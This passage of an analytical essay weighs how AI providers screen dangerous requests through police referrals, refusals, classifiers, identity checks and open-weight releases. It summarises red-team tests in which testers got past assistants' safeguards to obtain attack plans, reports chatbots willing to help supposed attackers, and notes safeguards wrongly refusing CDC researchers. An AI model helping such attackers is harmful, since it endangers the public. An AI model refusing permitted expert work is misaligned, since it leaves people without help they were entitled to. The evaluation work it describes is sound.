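Only about one referral in 18 concerns a real plotter, and 20 plotters still get through.

Referring all 530 may still be right. By the rule for answering a stranger, it is worthwhile if referring a plotter does more than about 17 times as much good as referring a harmless person does harm. Preventing a massacre is surely worth 17 mistaken police visits, but the police may not manage to prevent one after a referral. If they stop one attack in ten, preventing an attack has to be worth about 170 mistaken visits. Most people would probably accept that too, as long as a mistaken visit is only embarrassing.

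Some mistakes would do far more harm. OpenAI cited the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil as evidence that its referrals work. Over two months, he had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and now wears an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt through his lawyer. According to Rijo, the lawyer also says that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without the chatbot's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see whether he had brought up the violence himself or the chatbot had led him to it. The referral may have saved a child's life, but one disputed case can't show how often referrals are right.

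The human reviewers are also a weak point. A tiny group at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. If the software in the example flagged twice as many harmless people, the same reviewers would have half as long for each and would probably make more mistakes of both kinds.

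### People who stop talking

One former reviewer compared the job to reading people's diaries. Most of those people presumably weren't planning anything, and some were using the assistant to get through a bad night. If they expect the police to come, they may not talk to anyone.

In 1976, in the Tarasoff case, California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many other states adopted similar duties. In *Doing Their Duty*, the economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared states over time and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have kept quiet about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because states that adopted such laws could have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not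 to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

The lesson may not fully carry over to AI assistants. A good therapist can treat a violent patient, so driving the patient away loses the chance to help. An assistant that writes a user's violent fantasies on request is not treating her, and losing her as a user might even do some good. Reporting therefore does the most harm where the assistant is best at calming people down.

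### When nobody holds a record

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no provider can see the conversation and flag it. Police may find it on his computer, but only after they have another reason to search. If reporting by providers becomes common and well known, the most careful plotters will have the most reason to switch to open-weight models, and providers will be left monitoring careless or distraught people.

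That would still help. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her, and many attackers in the older studies told friends and relatives who could have turned them in. People in that state of mind don't reliably avoid detection. A more cautious person with a private model may still need to buy materials, and Aldawsari's supplier would have received the same order wherever he had found his instructions.

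## Refusals, identity checks and open models

AI providers seldom have reason to call the police, but they decide millions of times a day whether to answer someone. Forum members and mentors make the same decision about strangers, usually knowing more about them. Companies do their own kind of vetting by training models to refuse, screening conversations with software, banning accounts, and giving wider access to people who can prove their identity.

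### What a provider can see

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They collect dangerous and harmless requests, have people or other AI models compare possible answers, and adjust the model until it tends to give the preferred one. The finished model's response depends mostly on the request. The reason a person gives for asking may also affect it, but the model can't check whether that reason is true. By contrast, a mentor who has known a pupil for a year has a fair idea of whether the pupil works in a laboratory and whether he holds a grudge.

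Al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia learned little from praise for Osama bin Laden, because anyone could offer it. Anyone can also type a reason for a request to an AI model, yet the stated reason strongly affects what models will answer. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models for a benchmark it published in July 2026. Changing only the stated purpose of a request raised the share of requests that models fulfilled from 17 to 42 percent.

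Some providers add classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation as it happens and stop it if it becomes dangerous. A classifier can judge the answer as well as the request, so it can catch a reply the model should not have given, much as a forum moderator deletes a post. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers had cut the success rate of artificial attempts to extract dangerous answers from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But according to CyberScoop, government testers have found a weakness so serious that the company rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them.

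Account bans usually depend on a person's pattern of use, which may reveal more than any single request. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, which ChatGPT refused to give. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from the evidence that the user was part of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. A human expert who refused to help with the campaign would probably never have seen the reports.

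A banned AI user loses little, though. Someone expelled from Darkode lost a reputation and contacts that might have taken years to build. An AI user can often open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or use somebody else's, as the French-speaking activist did with stolen keys.

### Checking the person

Verified-access programmes base access on who is asking. In August 2025 OpenAI announced one that offers vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of GPT-5. In February 2026 it started another for cybersecurity, in which individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams.

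Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. According to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*, Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared criminals would use it to find serious software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair such flaws first.

A job at a virology laboratory is a signal much harder to produce than a typed explanation. It takes years to earn, and the employer has already done some vetting, a little like a sponsor who vouches for a new member of a cybercrime forum.

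The earlier rule for answering a stranger helps explain why a provider would want such a signal. Suppose 10,000 people ask an advanced virology question, one of them means harm, and answering that person does 50,000 times as much harm as answering an honest person does good. The provider should then answer only if the chance that an asker is honest exceeds 50,000/50,001, or 99.998 percent. Here it is only 99.99 percent, so the provider should refuse everyone.

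Suppose the provider adds an identity check. Eighty percent of honest askers pass, and the dangerous one has a 5 percent chance of passing. Anyone who passes is about 99.9994 percent likely to be honest, so the provider can answer. About 8,000 honest people now get help, but the other 2,000 still don't.

Many of those 2,000 are probably amateurs, students, or researchers at institutions the provider has never heard of. The amateur biologists who drafted codes of conduct in 2011 may have no employer to vouch for them. A good mentor can take on a self-taught person after seeing what he has built, but a provider that relies on job titles will overlook him. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is fairer to amateurs because individuals can apply.

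Affiliation is also rather weak evidence of good intentions. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, was responsible, but he died before he could stand trial. If the dangerous asker in the example had a job like Ivins's, his chance of passing the check would be about 80 percent instead of 5. Passing would then be no evidence of good intentions, and the provider should go back to refusing everyone.

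### Honest people turned away

Safeguards sometimes block people an identity check should let through. Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. A verified-access programme can prevent this, but only if researchers join before the outbreak.

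Mistaken refusals fall mostly on people who work or study near dangerous subjects, and average error rates hide this. Anthropic's early classifiers stopped an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, and a version from January 2026 stopped about 0.05 percent. On 100 million conversations a day, that would be a drop from 380,000 mistaken refusals to 50,000. A virologist could meet them every week while most users never see one. Even so, refusals are a much less wasteful barrier than ridicule, which drives away beginners in every subject.

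Safety tests that use only harmful requests can miss this problem, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that scores models on both harmful requests and harmless requests about the same kind of harm, with more weight on the harmful ones. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context. That is a sensible place to start, but the right answer to many honest experts' questions depends on context, and a test that presents a request without context can't show whether the person asking should have had an answer.

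### How well refusals hold

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four AI platforms it had identified as most used. Its staff sought help with a bombing from two of them and with an attack on the electricity grid from the other two. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that safeguards were triggered in every case, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the testers got past them every time. Each assistant produced a plan in under 12 hours, and GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

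GAO identifies the assistants only by letter in its results, so readers can't tell which company did worst. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

The information was not new, but GAO says the assistants assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. GAO describes no comparison group that used only a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. The testers also did not have to fear a suspended account or a call to the police, and they may have been more skilled than most people who would want such a plan. Four successes out of four show that a persistent person can get past the safeguards, but not how many people would persist. Hacking forum members complained that safeguards got in their way, which suggests that some people give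 up.

For its July benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 requests in English to 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. It accepted the first answer each time, so the results show what people get without persisting. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases, and in another 15 percent they opened with a refusal but then answered. Around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

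A third of the responses were helpful, although ICCT describes this result as a third of the models giving helpful responses. All 27 models could therefore have helped some of the time.

In October the organisation released results for more than 130 models and reported that three in five had failed. By its definition, a model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scores below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. That is a strict standard. Suppose each model receives 300 requests on such subjects and has only a 0.3 percent chance of answering each one fully. The chance that it gives at least one full answer is

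1 − 0.997^300 ≈ 0.59

So about three in five models would fail even though they withheld a full answer 99.7 percent of the time. Some of the real failures were much worse because people had deliberately removed the safeguards from some of the models.

The strict standard makes sense if one answer is enough to make an attack possible, but less sense for a beginner who needs weeks of teaching, because he has to keep getting answers.

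How much an answer helps also depends on what the person could have found alone. For the July benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism ran equivalent web searches and compared the models' answers with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that on explosives and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once, and nine gave accurate, usable detail. Beginners are worse at searching, so they may gain more than this comparison suggests, provided that they can carry out what they read, which the benchmark did not test.

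The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons. *Guardrails Under Test* suggests that developers had prepared for the questions they expected. A friend who heard about a planned stabbing would be just as alarmed as one who heard about a bomb.

A friend might also try to talk the person out of it, but few chatbots did so in tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Eight of the chatbots were willing to help. Snapchat's My AI and Claude mostly refused, but only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers, according to *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.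 Companies have released newer models since then, so the results may have changed.

| Test | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN, late 2025 | Chatbots willing to help a supposed teenage attacker | 8 of 10 |
| GAO, spring 2026 | Assistants that gave a feasible plan to persistent testers | 4 of 4 |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Single responses that gave usable help | About a third |
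| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | Models with one full answer on a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90 | Three in five |

Differences between companies matter because someone refused by one company's assistant can ask another's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Suppose three assistants always refuse a certain request and a fourth refuses it half the time. Someone who asks each of them once has a 50 percent chance of getting an answer, and the three stricter companies can do nothing to lower it. Joliot put other fission physicists in a similar position in 1939 by refusing to withhold his results.

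### Models without a provider

When someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company screens the conversation, bans the account or asks for a name. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, but users can undo that training.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024, scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. A version without its safeguards scored about 3, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026).

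People share such altered models openly. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, lists more than 6,000 whose refusals people have removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models, and Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 project pages advertising uncensored or unprotected models in late September 2026. These counts use different definitions, and many of the pages probably offer copies of the same models. The counts are also a poor guide to how many people use the models and for what.

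There is little evidence of violent use. Tech Against Terrorism found no terrorist or extremist group using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. Criminals run online services on such models, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. But someone who runs one on their own computer leaves no record with a provider, so we would expect to hear of few cases even if there were many.

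### How far behind are they?

A model that never refuses may still give poor instruction. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than current assistants, and removing a model's refusals can damage its other abilities. But the best open-weight models are much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months in that field.

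British and American government evaluators tested a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to break in, even when its developer was still running it. In July 2026, the developer released the model's files for anyone to download.

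With a gap this short, a refusal mostly delays misuse. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in the relevant subjects too, one with similar abilities would appear in about February or March 2027. The gap in biology may well be longer, especially if developers filter dangerous material out of training data. Defenders can use the delay to repair software, but can do much less in that time to protect people from a virus.

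A model doesn't have to be the best in the world to answer many of a beginner's questions, such as what a confusing manual means or why an attempt failed, or to encourage someone to keep going. Refusals by the leading companies therefore restrict access to difficult knowledge more than they restrict access to the patient, basic teaching that beginners often failed to get from other people.

For now, some open models are so large that most people can't use them without going through a gatekeeper. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for an ordinary person's computer, so a user has to rent machines or find someone who offers the model as a service. Companies that rent out machines could ask customers who they are. However, *Guardrails Under Test* warns that somebody in a permissive country could offer a model stripped of its refusals to anyone with an account.

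Governments could test open-weight models before developers release them. A voluntary US programme announced in June 2026 would let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. But officials have told companies that it will not cover open-weight models, according to Reuters reporting cited in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Testing before release seems more important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards, whereas a company can still restrict a closed model.

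Tech Against Terrorism wants independent safety tests, models whose safeguards are harder to remove, and limits on distributing altered versions. It does not want a ban on open-weight models. Hugging Face told reporters that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, and that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations could undermine open research. Meta said that its models go through safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful uses, but it can do little to enforce those policies against someone who has already downloaded the files.

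Limits on sharing would also have drawbacks. Hospitals and governments use open-weight models to keep their data on their own machines. For an amateur biologist who fails an identity check, an open-weight model may be the only assistant that will answer his questions.
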